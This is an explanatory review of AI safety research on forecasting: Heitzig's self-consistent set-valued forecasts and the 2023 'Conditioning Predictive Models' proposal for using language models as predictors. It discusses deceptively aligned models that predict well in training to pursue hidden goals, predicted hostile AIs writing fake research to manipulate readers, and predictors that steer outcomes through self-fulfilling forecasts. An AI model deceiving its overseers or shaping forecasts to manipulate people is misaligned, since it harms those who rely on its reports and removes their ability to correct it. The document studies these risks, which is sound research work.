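To keep the oracle from choosing among several correct answers, Heitzig proposes that it report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however the reader narrows it down.

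Let C be a set of probabilities, and let f(C) be the probability of the event once the oracle has reported C. When C contains one number, this is the familiar reaction function. When C is empty, the oracle has given no information, and f(∅) is the baseline. Readers who hear C may settle on any part of it and act as if that part had been the whole answer. Heitzig's operator F collects the results of every such reading:

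F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

He calls C strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. The answer then contains exactly the probabilities that some reading of it would produce.

Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak. If 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass and neither contains the other, so the oracle again has to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, for every question.

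With the stronger requirement, a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest answer. A set is safe if no reading of it leads to a probability outside it. The whole range from 0 to 1 is safe. If several sets are safe, so is their overlap, because any reading of the overlap is also a reading of each set, so it leads back into all of them. The overlap of all safe sets is therefore the smallest safe set. It can't contain unreachable probabilities, since removing them would leave a smaller safe set. It also can't be empty, because a reader may always ignore the answer, which puts the baseline in every safe set. The argument works even if the reaction function has jumps.

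For the original bank, Heitzig's version for intervals is easy to calculate. It assumes that depositors who hear a range never react more strongly or more weakly than they would to some single number within it. If they hear nothing, the bank fails with probability 0.1, so the answer must include 0.1. If they settle on 0.1, the probability becomes 0.15, so the answer must include that too. Settling on 0.15 leads to 0.175, then 0.1875, and so on towards 0.2. The smallest interval containing all of these is

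[0.1, 0.2].

However depositors read the interval, the bank's chance of failure stays within it. The lower end is what the counterfactual oracle reports, and the upper end is the fixed point that ordinary training reaches. The width shows how much the depositors' reaction can change the chance of failure. If they didn't react, the interval would shrink to the single number 0.1.

If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely and the reaction function is continuous, the interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. Self-defeating forecasts don't satisfy the first condition, but a smallest interval still exists. In the traffic example, where a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam 1 − p, a baseline of 0.3 gives [0.3, 0.7], whose endpoints are the two values the persistent forecaster alternated between forever.

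### Which fixed points the set includes

When there are several fixed points, the interval depends heavily on the baseline. For the first S-shaped bank, a baseline of 0.49 gives the interval [0.1, 0.49], and a baseline of 0.51 gives [0.51, 0.9]. Heitzig defends leaving out the other fixed points on the grounds that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting would never reach them.

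Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. If no answer is given, the probability is 0.4. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that the actual probability, although 0.8 is unstable. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the probability back towards 0.4, so announcing the range from 0.1 to 0.9 leads to a probability of about 0.41.

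The least self-consistent set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline lies below the unstable point and repeated correction leads down to 0.1. The gaps arise because the pull towards 0.4 violates the assumption about how people react to ranges. If the answer must be an interval, filling the gaps gives [0.10, 0.40].

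Heitzig also defines an even-handed version, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every fixed point. For the startup this is [0.10, 0.90], from which the founder can learn that success is possible but little else. The least set is more informative but could discourage her from a venture that might have worked. Heitzig leaves open which is better. Either way, the designers choose the rule in advance, so the oracle has nothing left to choose. Neither version favours high or low probabilities as such, so asking about failure instead of success would give the same answer with each probability subtracted from 1.

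### The cost of not choosing

A forecast given as a set can still do harm. For the bank with f(p) = 0.009 + 0.99p, the answer is [0.009, 0.9], and if depositors fix on the upper end, the chance of failure rises to 0.9. Depositors can at least see from the range how much depends on their own reaction, which they couldn't see from either number alone. A regulator who needs one number for a decision still has to choose it.

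Calculating the set also takes a lot of computation when several quantities are linked. Heitzig's general method rounds the answer outwards along a fixed list of directions, so that the result is never too precise. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for two linked probabilities takes about 1.4 million directions, and this count grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

The most serious difficulty is finding f, because the system has to estimate how people would react to many answers it will never give. If it estimates the depositors' response as 0.8 instead of 0.5, the bank's interval grows from [0.1, 0.2] to [0.1, 0.5]. Heitzig would train a network to forecast the probability that follows each possible report, score it on the report made, and leave the search for the smallest set to a separate program. He suggests this program as a tie-break for the Scientist AI design. The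 network's estimates for the other reports can't be scored against outcomes, like forecasts for projects that nobody funds, yet they help determine what the program publishes. Heitzig therefore requires that the network's training signal not depend on which set the program selects. Otherwise, the network could learn to distort its estimates and regain the choice that the set was supposed to remove.

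## The case for conditioning language models, as made in 2023

Each design so far starts with a purpose-built predictor, but by 2022 AI companies had already built very large predictors for other reasons. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the internet, and people use it by giving it the start of a document to continue. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues (2023) asked how people could safely use much stronger models of this kind. They proposed giving the model observations that make useful human work, such as good research, the most likely continuation.

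### Simulators

Much of the picture came from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined systems into agents, oracles and genies, which carry out one order at a time. As the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which govern both a hunting animal and a falling rock without sharing the animal's aims. Similarly, a language model can produce the words of a scheming or a saintly character without being either.

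Hubinger and colleagues adopted janus's thesis that people can use one predictor for many different goals by choosing what it predicts. Adam Jermyn had already written several posts in 2022 exploring how to make that choice. One of his ideas was to condition the model on a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories, so that the researchers in the predicted text have years to work before anyone builds a powerful AI.

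### What the cameras record

The paper's central example comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is still an image of a diamond. Someone who used the model to choose a security plan might therefore choose one that only looks good on camera. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to extract the model's information about the diamond itself. Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with the model if nobody ever managed to extract it.

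A language model's camera, in an extended sense, is the process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. To predict this data well, the model needs some representation of both the world and the process. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it could predict well by imitating one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly.

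Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as inference backwards and then forwards. The model is given an observation, infers which hidden states of the world probably produced it, and uses those states to predict further observations. The inference can also go from later events to earlier ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably in the ground yesterday. A reader doubted that a network works this way, and a co-author replied that the description was only a way to think about a predictor, and that they didn't expect literal backward inference inside one.

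People can give the model only observations, never facts. Suppose a model has learned that 10% of banks are insolvent. Sound banks publish a clean audit 95% of the time, and insolvent banks manage to publish one half the time. Someone who wants a story about a sound bank conditions on a clean audit. The probability that the bank in the story is insolvent is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.055.

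About one story in eighteen will still be about an insolvent bank with a misleading audit. If sound banks also get a good report from the regulator 95% of the time, and insolvent ones get it 10% of the time whatever their audit, conditioning on both the audit and the report lowers the probability of insolvency to about 0.006. The probability stays above zero as long as some insolvent bank could have produced the same documents. Similarly, a web address attached to an article is better evidence of where the article appeared than a newspaper's name in the text, but somebody could still have faked it.

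A prompt is the simplest way to condition a model. Developers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen material, when the observation is too long for a prompt. Reinforcement learning offers a way to impose an indirect condition, such as "a text that people would rate as helpful". In 2022 Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez showed when this amounts to conditioning in the strict sense. If training maximises a reward r(x) for each text x, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model's distribution π₀, the ideal result gives each text a probability proportional to

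π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For example, suppose a helpful text starts with probability 0.1 and an unhelpful one with 0.9, and the helpful text's reward is 2 points higher. Its probability rises to about 0.15 with β = 4 and to about 0.45 with β = 1. With no penalty, the model produces only the text with the highest reward.

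Real training only approximates this. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, only selects a conditional of the original model and doesn't turn it into some kind of agent. They thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

### Predicting alignment researchers

Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced text saying that there was unfortunately no single solution and then describing what one might involve. This is a reasonable prediction, since a web page with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution.

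They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote the introduction to a report that "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and outlined its later parts. Both outputs were first attempts, not the best of many samples.

The experiment shows that a few words can change the kind of document a model predicts. It is much weaker evidence that they can get a model to produce its best work, because the second text contained only the promise of a solution. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as the basic difficulty with observations. They had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and couldn't tell whether it was the best solution the model could produce. The model had also been fine-tuned, and the same prefix didn't seem to work on an older model that had only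 been pre-trained, which is the initial training on a large body of text.

The more ambitious version is to obtain work that doesn't exist yet, for example by conditioning on a page from the Alignment Forum in 2050 to read what researchers will have learned by then. But a model trained only on text from the past may not treat the page as coming from the future. It may assign a higher probability to someone today having written the page with a false date, and so predict fiction. Or it may predict a counterfactual version of today's world in which such a page exists.

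Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly predicted the present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date. When they asked a related model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often accepted an excerpt dated before 2022 and rejected the same excerpt with a later date. But it might also reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100. It accepted a report on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and a report on snow in New York dated July. Since the model missed these clues, it may not have been judging dates by the content, and the researchers drew only a weak conclusion.

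"Conditioning Predictive Models: Risks and Strategies" suggested two ways to get real forecasts from a language model. Developers could train the model on text in the order people wrote it, so that at every stage it has seen only the past and has to predict what came next. It would mostly learn to predict over short periods, though, and a model that can forecast the next day might not be able to forecast the next decade. Alternatively, developers could label each training document with its true date and web address, then ask for a document from a reliable site with a future date. They would have to keep false labels out of the training data, or the model would learn that they can be wrong.

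Hubinger and colleagues did not say whether it is better to have a model predict the present or the future. A model restricted to the present can supply only what somebody might plausibly write today. A full solution to alignment would be so surprising today that the model might assign it a strange origin, such as a hostile AI. The future leaves more time for human progress, but it may also contain more powerful AI systems.

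### Where the plan depends on myopia

All of this assumes that the model's output shows what it expects to find. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is myopic in the stronger sense, about each single output. They say a purely predictive model would therefore never turn the world into a giant computer to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. Myopia limits the predictor's own aims, but not those of the people or machines whose words it predicts.

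The assumption matters as soon as an output is longer than one token, because the model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next. Suppose someone asks for a month of news about a bank, one day at a time, and the evidence suggests a 1% chance that the bank closes on the first day. A myopic model predicts a closure about once in a hundred tries. A model that optimized for accuracy over the whole month could predict one much more often, because a closed bank makes little news and the remaining days would be easy to predict. The reader would mistake the closure for a forecast of the likely outcome. Such a model could also fill a research report with platitudes because they are easier to predict than a proof.

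The risk grows when people feed the results of one run into the next, for instance to get ten years of research in ten steps. A model could shape the first step to simplify the rest. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the model's only objective were its short-run score, as long as it couldn't tell which step it was on or would cooperate with its other runs. Hudson and Treutlein had already warned about this acausal influence.

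Myopia also supports the hope that the model is a predictor at all. A deceptive model, in the paper's sense, has some other goal and predicts well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. This strategy only makes sense if the model cares about the future. If the model is not myopic, good predictions in training no longer show that it will keep predicting honestly after release.

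Pre-training uses text that already exists, so it never rewards a model for predicting worse now to score better later. As with other training on past data, the model could still learn to do this. Even a perfectly myopic model could choose a forecast for its effect on the event it forecasts, which Hubinger and colleagues treated as a separate danger.

### Why pre-training might produce a plain predictor

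Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to really have the goal its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues considered it easier for predictors than for any other safe and competitive approach they knew of. They began with nine guesses about what a language model might be doing internally and dropped four that they expected to fail at human-level tasks, leaving five. They ruled out one of the four, a loose collection of rules of thumb, with little more argument than that predicting people, who plan, should require some planning machinery.

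| Candidate | What it tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minimiser | What the training set contains, on the assumption that it is in training | Takes the output with the lowest loss |
| Maximiser of long-run accuracy | Prompts and their correct continuations over a long period | Takes the policy with the best total, even if some predictions are poor |
| Deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips | Takes whatever serves that goal |
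| General inductor | Every process that might be producing its data, including a simulation | Averages their next outputs, weighted by probability |
| Predictor with fixed cameras | One physical process, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives what that process will most likely record next |

They want the predictor with fixed cameras. Their argument for expecting something like it compares lengths of description. Any model that performs well needs a good representation of the world, whatever its goal. If W is the length of that representation and G the extra length needed to state the goal, the total is

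W + G.

W is about the same for an honest predictor and a deceptive agent, so which one a preference for simple models favors depends on G. The goal of satisfying human preferences takes a long description, even for a system that knows everything about the world, because the description must still specify what counts as a preference and whose preferences count. A deceptive agent can avoid that length because it needs only a short goal of its own and can work out during training what its overseers want to see. If each extra bit of description halved a model's chances, a saving of 20 bits would make the deceptive model about a million times more likely.

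Most of that saving disappears when the task is prediction. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in W. Once a model has W, "predict the next token" takes so little to state that a deceptive goal would be hardly any shorter.

The argument builds on Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which describes two ways training might produce deception. In the first, which Hubinger calls high path dependence, separate training runs can end in very different models, so the order in which a model learns things matters. The model picks up a rough substitute for the intended goal, comes to understand its training before anyone has corrected the substitute, and then has a reason to hide it. In the second, low path dependence, the order matters little and training tends to produce the simplest model that performs well. Both require a complicated intended goal, which gives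 the model time to understand its situation in the first case and makes a substitute goal shorter by comparison in the second. A simple goal like prediction therefore weakens both arguments. A commenter on the talk questioned the whole second scenario, arguing that a deceptive model must also locate the training objective somewhere in its representation of the world to perform well.

The weak point is the camera, because "predict the next token" is a complete goal only if the model also has a rule for what counts as its data in situations that training never covered. The shortest rule may be to consider every process that could have produced the data, but a model that does this is a general inductor, which has its own dangers. A rule that allows only physical cameras takes longer to state. A deceptive agent could do without the rule by working out which predictions would help it gain power,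 though it would still need a way to measure progress towards its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the comparison depends on whether the rule or the way of measuring progress takes longer to describe. Nobody has measured either length, but they advised developers to collect data as simply as possible.

They gave two further reasons that don't depend on counting bits. First, pre-training doesn't reward long-term results, so a model would have to acquire long-term aims without direct encouragement. Second, pre-training gives a model relatively little reason to understand its own place in the world, which it would need to do to be deceptive. They qualified the first reason by noting that a model must learn to represent long-term planning to predict people, and that later training might lead it to use that capacity for its own planning. They expected this to be more likely under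 reinforcement learning.

A reader, Jacob Pfau, objected to the second reason when the same text appeared as a forum post (evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023; evhub is Hubinger's username). He argued that developers filter their data more and more strictly, and that a model that understands how they do so can predict the filtered data better. Hubinger agreed that such knowledge helps in pre-training, but thought it helps less there than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

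### The probabilities they gave

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that pre-training was "relatively unlikely" to produce deceptive agents, and that predictive models had a decent chance of turning out as intended by default. They hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internals would address the remaining risk. They gave no numbers for any of these judgments.

Hubinger later gave figures in the discussion under *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023 that was published about a year later. He first put the chance that pre-training, alone or with light further training, would produce a coherent deceptive agent at about 1%. When a critic called this too low, he changed it to 5% and mentioned a talk in which he had said 5 to 10%. He had earlier forecast about 30%, but that was for language models in general, including those that go through heavier training after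 pre-training.

The critic also guessed about 5%, for models that pre-training alone had made good enough to replace all human experts. But the critic gave little weight to the argument from simplicity, since an exact account of how developers collected some text isn't obviously shorter than an exact account of how they rated a model's answers. The critic found the points about myopia and self-knowledge more convincing. The agreement on 5% is therefore little evidence that the simplicity argument, the main one for that figure, is sound.

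### Keeping up, and the limit of human ability

A safe method does little good if everyone prefers a stronger unsafe one, so Hubinger and colleagues asked how hard the right model would be to build and how much it could do. They were fairly confident about the first question. In early 2023 developers used most of their computing power on pre-training, and fine-tuning seemed mainly to bring out abilities that a model already had. If fine-tuning only selects a conditional, careful conditioning is a variation on what companies were already doing, with some extra work to choose safe conditions. If fine-tuning turns the model into something else, companies would have to abandon fine-tuning or change it substantially, which might make the method uncompetitive.

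On the second point, they conceded that the method has a limit. They wanted the model to predict only people, because an AI whose output it predicts might be hostile. The method can therefore supply only what some group of people could produce. Asking for more doesn't help, because the most likely source of a superhuman result is a superhuman AI, and the model would predict that AI's output. They put the limit at roughly what highly capable people could achieve together in five years under perfect conditions.

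A predictor could still be more useful than a model trained to imitate particular researchers. There is no reason to expect the imitator to do better work than those researchers, whereas a predictor can describe researchers it has never seen, with better colleagues and more time. Even predicting one existing researcher could be useful, because people do much better work on some days than on others, and the prediction could always be conditioned on the researcher being in a good mood and well rested. To stay safe, users should ask for no more than the model is capable of. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying less and less likely conditions and stopping when the results no longer improve, because past that point a less likely condition adds risk without improving quality.

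An agent might still outperform a predictor below the ceiling. Hubinger and colleagues worried more about how a model divides up a long problem when it reasons in writing than about planning, since the people in the predicted text can plan. A predicted human breaks the problem into steps that suit humans, while an agent could learn to choose steps that suit the machine. Telling the predicted human to allow for the machine's strengths would introduce an AI into the predicted text, which the researchers were trying to avoid. Prediction also uses some of a model's capacity on details such as synonyms and formatting, though less when the prompt fixes the style.

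Conditioning also creates a problem for ordinary products, because a model that predicts a helpful human will claim to be human if a customer asks. The European Union's draft AI law already included a proposed ban on AI systems impersonating humans without disclosing it. A second model could rewrite the answers to sound as if an AI were speaking, or the first model could predict a person pretending to be an AI.

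Hubinger and colleagues offered conditioning as a temporary solution. They hoped that the first language models able to transform the world would still be below the ceiling, and that people could use them to work out how to align later, stronger models. One later critic thought that waiting for models big enough to use in this way would be riskier than training smaller models in the ordinary way to do the same work. The plan also requires that people could work out how to align the stronger models in a few years without help from AI, and nobody knew in 2023 whether they could.

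## The dangers the 2023 authors found in their own plan

Even a predictor that works as intended can pass on dangerous text, because it predicts whatever most likely produced the document its users ask for. Hubinger and colleagues devoted the largest part of their paper to this problem and two related ones. They assumed they already had the myopic predictor they wanted and asked what could still go wrong.

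### When the likeliest author is an AI

They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI" to continue. It produced a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author's name before the article instead of after it, the model gave "Sophia". It may have inferred from its own prose that the author was a machine. But there are more mundane explanations. Bylines at the end may be more common in machine-written articles, and fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

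Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to grow as AI systems wrote more of the internet and wrote it better. They compared it with chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from an exceptional person, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. Similarly, the better the research someone asks a model to predict, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it.

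That becomes dangerous if the predicted AI is hostile. Suppose someone asks the model for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. Humans are unlikely to finish one by then, so the model may assign a higher probability to a hostile AI having written a convincing fake to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Such an AI would only have to publish the fake in its own world. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) suggests that it might do so because it suspects it is inside a simulation, or because it wants influence in worlds where nobody has built it.

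Hubinger and colleagues thought that even a rough prediction of this AI's writing could do harm, just as a human researcher trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write should not be trusted. The model could predict such an AI without examples in its training data, as long as it gives some probability to one existing. Every request for work beyond human ability makes it more probable that such an AI wrote the text. Models are therefore likely to start predicting malign superintelligences before anyone has built one.

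The paper acknowledges that predicting the future is safe only if that future is unlikely to contain misaligned AI. The method then works only where things were going to go well anyway, so it does nothing to lower the overall risk. To be worth using, it needs conditions that make the predicted world safer than the one people expect to live in.

### How unlikely a request can safely be

There is a limit to how far such conditions can help. Let a be the model's credence (the probability it assigns) that a malign AI able to fake any observation already exists. Let h be the probability that humans would produce the requested text without one. If the AI would certainly produce the text, the probability that it did is

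a / (a + (1 − a)h).

Hubinger and colleagues give no figures for either quantity, so the ones here are illustrative. With a = 0.001 and h = 0.0001, the result is about 0.91. The model initially assigned such an AI a very low probability, but the result is high because it assigned human success a probability ten times lower.

| Chance that humans produce the text (h) | Chance of an AI author if a = 0.001 | Chance of an AI author if a = 0.00001 |
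|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 50% |

If a request is less likely than the credence a, the model will therefore predict the AI more often than not. Adding evidence of a safe world doesn't lower that credence, because an AI that can fake anything can fake that evidence too. Uncertainty about what rival laboratories have built might be enough to make it quite high by the time a model is strong enough to be useful.

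james.lucassen and evhub turn this into a rule for when to stop. They assume that reading one manipulated answer is fatal. At h = 0.0001 and a = 0.001, the answer comes from humans only 9% of the time, so people with a better than 9% chance of succeeding some other way should not make the request. One of those other ways is simply to carry on with the research themselves.

The results depend most on the assumption that the AI would certainly produce the requested text. If only one such AI in a hundred would do so, the results are roughly those in the right-hand column. Adam Jermyn pressed this point in the discussion of the post. If people choose at random among ten equally useful requests, the AI has to guess which one they will make. With h = 0.0001 for each request, a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly lowers the chance of an AI author from 91% to about 50%.

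Lucassen replied that this is no better than a vaguer request. If no two of the ten can come true together, the chance that humans fulfil one of them is 0.001, and asking for "any of these ten" also gives 50%. Jermyn agreed that, in practice, the request should be as unspecific as possible while still being sufficient. Lucassen still wanted a proof before giving up on randomising, since it might bring a benefit without a trade-off in a more complicated case.

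### Choosing a safer world to predict

One way to keep AI out of the prediction is to condition on events that would hold it back, such as a collapse in chip supplies, a catastrophic solar flare or a long slump in AI research. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable, as long as the model assigns them a high enough probability.

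However, the model may assign an event a different probability than its users do. If it has learned enough about international politics to assign nuclear war a very low probability, a condition that includes one could fall below the floor without anyone noticing. In an earlier post, *conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Jermyn preferred milder conditions. For instance, a United States ban on exporting designs for AI chips is the sort of thing governments do, and would delay AI by a few years while new factories were built. Those years could leave time for a larger change, such as the rise of a religion that finds dignity only in human work. The delay needs to come first because a sudden and convenient change in human values would itself suggest that an AI had caused it.

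All these conditions reduce the chance that somebody builds a powerful AI later, but not the chance that one already exists, which sets the floor. Restricting predictions to the next few months has the same weakness, and makes it even less likely that the answer to an ambitious request would come from humans.

Users could try to make the predicted AI friendly, rather than exclude AI from the prediction, by conditioning on every major laboratory adopting some safer way of building it. But they would have to know which way is safer, and if they did, they could build that system themselves. A prediction might still help if the predicted world had things the real one lacks, such as better coordination or more thorough testing. Users could also condition on vague news reports that some technique had worked. That helps if the model gives the technique some chance of working, but if it gives it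 no chance, it will predict a world where the reports result from error or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues thought the idea useful mainly as a backstop, in case an attempt to exclude AI had failed.

Predicting the past is the only one of these remedies that lowers the model's credence in a hidden superintelligence. Developers would train the model on text from before powerful AI was plausible and ask only about the years up to the present. The right-hand column of the table shows that a hundredfold reduction in this credence would cut the probability that a request came from an AI from 91% to 9%. The drawbacks are less training data and a narrower choice of questions.

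More recent work gives some idea of how much ability a model loses when it is trained only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on about 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43% of an easy set of science questions correctly, against 77% for a smaller model trained on modern text, though some of that gap may come from the questions' modern wording. Keeping later information out was also hard, because scanned books carry library stamps and editors' notes from later years, and the team could not be sure it had removed them all. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, but according to Luo and colleagues, it can name the American president of 1936.

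The 2023 plan could use a much later cutoff than these, such as 2015 or 2020, which would give the model far more data to learn from. Researchers in finance have already trained families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. The largest that Luo and colleagues mention has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a system meant to produce years of advanced research.

An easier variant is to train the model on everything and then ask it about a past that didn't happen, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. A model whose training data shows there was no such war may treat the request as fiction, or as evidence that something had tampered with the record. It may also be unable to keep that data from influencing its predictions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 questions from forecasting tournaments and found that telling a model to use only knowledge from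 before a certain date does not make it forecast as if it lacked later information. An instruction in a prompt is a weaker tool than the detailed conditioning Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, but the result counts against the easier variant.

Developers could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data. The model might then learn that its camera never records what an AI writes. But if even a little AI text slipped through, the rule "never predict an AI" would no longer fit the data. Nobody knows how to control what a model learns about its camera. Hubinger and colleagues' most serious objection is that a superintelligence could get people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass any filter.

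### Asking for less at a time

If no choice of world is safe enough, users can ask for less, but chaining small requests brings the danger back. Suppose a piece of research has a 1% chance of coming from humans by a given date, so that with a = 0.001 the model predicts an AI author 9% of the time. If users add the result to the prompt as though it existed today and ask for another piece just as unlikely, the chance that humans produced both is 0.01%, and the share of AI authors rises to 91%. Jermyn's post makes the same point about bringing back five years of research and then asking for five more, since research that appears overnight almost guarantees that a powerful AI is involved.

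Separate runs on separate parts of the problem avoid this compounding. Each run still has a 9% chance of coming from an AI, and the chance that at least one does rises to about 17% after two independent runs. If the probability for each run is p, users can expect to get an answer from a hostile AI after about 1/p runs, or eleven here. The total risk grows more slowly if the runs are correlated. In the extreme case, the model has enough information to determine whether hostile AI exists and only its users are unsure, so further runs add no risk. Users could also compare many answers and take the majority view, provided that no single bad prediction can do damage before they compare them.

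Parallel runs suit research that divides into many small problems. They help little if alignment needs one long chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues were also pessimistic about most schemes that feed a model's answers back into it.

Another modest request is for advice on how people should condition the model. Humans are more likely to work that out than to solve alignment, so the answer is more likely to come from a human. There may also be no safe method, and a laboratory that learned this only after building the model would have wasted whatever lead it had. Hubinger and colleagues gave little weight to a different idea, accepting only answers in the form of proofs that a computer can check. They knew no way to state most useful requests formally, and a person who reads a proof can still be deceived by something in it.

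The remaining option is never to ask for more than people could plausibly produce. The other remedies then raise the limit of safe requests from what an average person would write towards the best that any group of humans could.

Hubinger still held the central argument in November 2025, when he applied it to reinforcement learning in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training it for results favours cruder characters, such as the AIs of fiction, whose misbehaviour is easy to spot. A stronger model can act out its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Training may then favour that character whether or not it is aligned, and a misaligned one could hide its misalignment much better.

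### Predicting a world that reads predictions

A world with AI probably also contains predictors, perhaps including the model itself. In the simplest case, the model recognises the text in its prompt as its own and tries to predict what it will write next, so any continuation is correct. In the notation of the bank example, f(p) = p, and every forecast is a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues expected developers to deal with this case for commercial reasons, because such a model would be useless.

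A model that considers how its forecast will affect the world is a harder case. Training on past data doesn't determine whether a model will do this, and old text is full of people who reason about the effects of their own predictions. The model might stop the regress of predicting its own prediction by making a rough guess about what it will say. That isn't necessarily dangerous, though nobody would know where the guess came from. It could instead search for an answer that stays true once people have read it.

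Hubinger and colleagues argued that even a model that myopically maximises its accuracy has an incentive to search in this way, and to prefer fixed points that are both stable and likely. A forecast at such a point brings about an outcome so predictable that the forecast is almost certain to be right. An example is the forecast of 0.95 for the bank whose other stable fixed point is 0.30. The paper assumes only that some predictors might plausibly maximise their accuracy, not that all will.

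"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives the example of a model trained on old share prices and news, whose users ask for a stock's price in a year's time and trade on the answer. If the model's predictions account for this trading, it may predict a fall, which makes the users sell and the price fall, though nobody asked for that outcome. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that, over longer periods, such predictions might tend to make the world more predictable, which could be bad because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

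The paper considers a safeguard in which readers refuse to carry out any plan that the model predicts will end badly. This restricts the model to futures that look good, which creates an incentive to search for predictable ones that please the reader. These may not actually be good, because people are poor judges of complicated and distant outcomes. In the stock-price example, even an obviously bad forecast can come true, because each shareholder who believes it does better by selling.

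### Removing the readers, then the other predictors

The obvious remedy is to condition on a world where nobody reads the forecast, but this may lead the model to predict that a hostile AI has already taken over, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor they have built. As with the counterfactual oracle, people can commit in advance to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. Users then condition on that result, which gives a more ordinary reason for the forecast to go unread.

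No AI can influence a truly random generator, so the result is not evidence of one. But the model receives only a report of the draw. Suppose the result comes up one time in a hundred and the model allows for the possibility that a hostile AI forged the report. With a = 0.001, the probability it assigns to that AI then rises from 0.1% to as much as 9%. People in the predicted world may take the draw as evidence that they are in a simulation, since it is rare in reality but certain in a simulation, and they might change their behaviour.

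Even with a perfect draw, other predictors can let a forecast affect its own outcome. Suppose people ignore this model's forecast for the original bank, but a second company's system works out what the forecast would have been and publishes it. Depositors react to the published figure, so the first model's unread forecast still influences the outcome, and the only consistent figure is again 0.2.

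Predicting the past looks better here, because no forecast can change events that are already over. But the model has to treat them as over, and its information always includes one later fact, that somebody built it. It might treat its own existence as fixed and predict only histories that lead to it, which brings back the self-reference that users were trying to avoid. Restricting questions to the years before the model's creation is only a partial fix, since that date could differ from one history to another. The resulting prophecies might come true only in worlds other than ours, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be tolerable. The past may also contain similar models. If the model predicts that they will answer as it does, it can choose a forecast that would be self-fulfilling for all of them at once.

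A consequence-blind predictor would avoid all of these dangers by ignoring any influence its predictions have. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach ideal, but they had no way to train for it either. They also doubted that anyone could list everything such a model must ignore, since each answer can even affect which questions people ask next.

They thought users could avoid hostile authors by predicting worlds without malign AI, but would probably have to predict worlds with no powerful AI at all to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. That rules out friendly AI as a backstop, because a friendly predictor creates the same self-fulfilling loop as a hostile one. Worlds with no powerful AI are also less likely, which brings them closer to the floor. Jermyn's post had already described this conflict: a future in which researchers never consult a predictive model is so improbable that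 the model may attribute it to an AI manipulating the world.

### Data from a simulation

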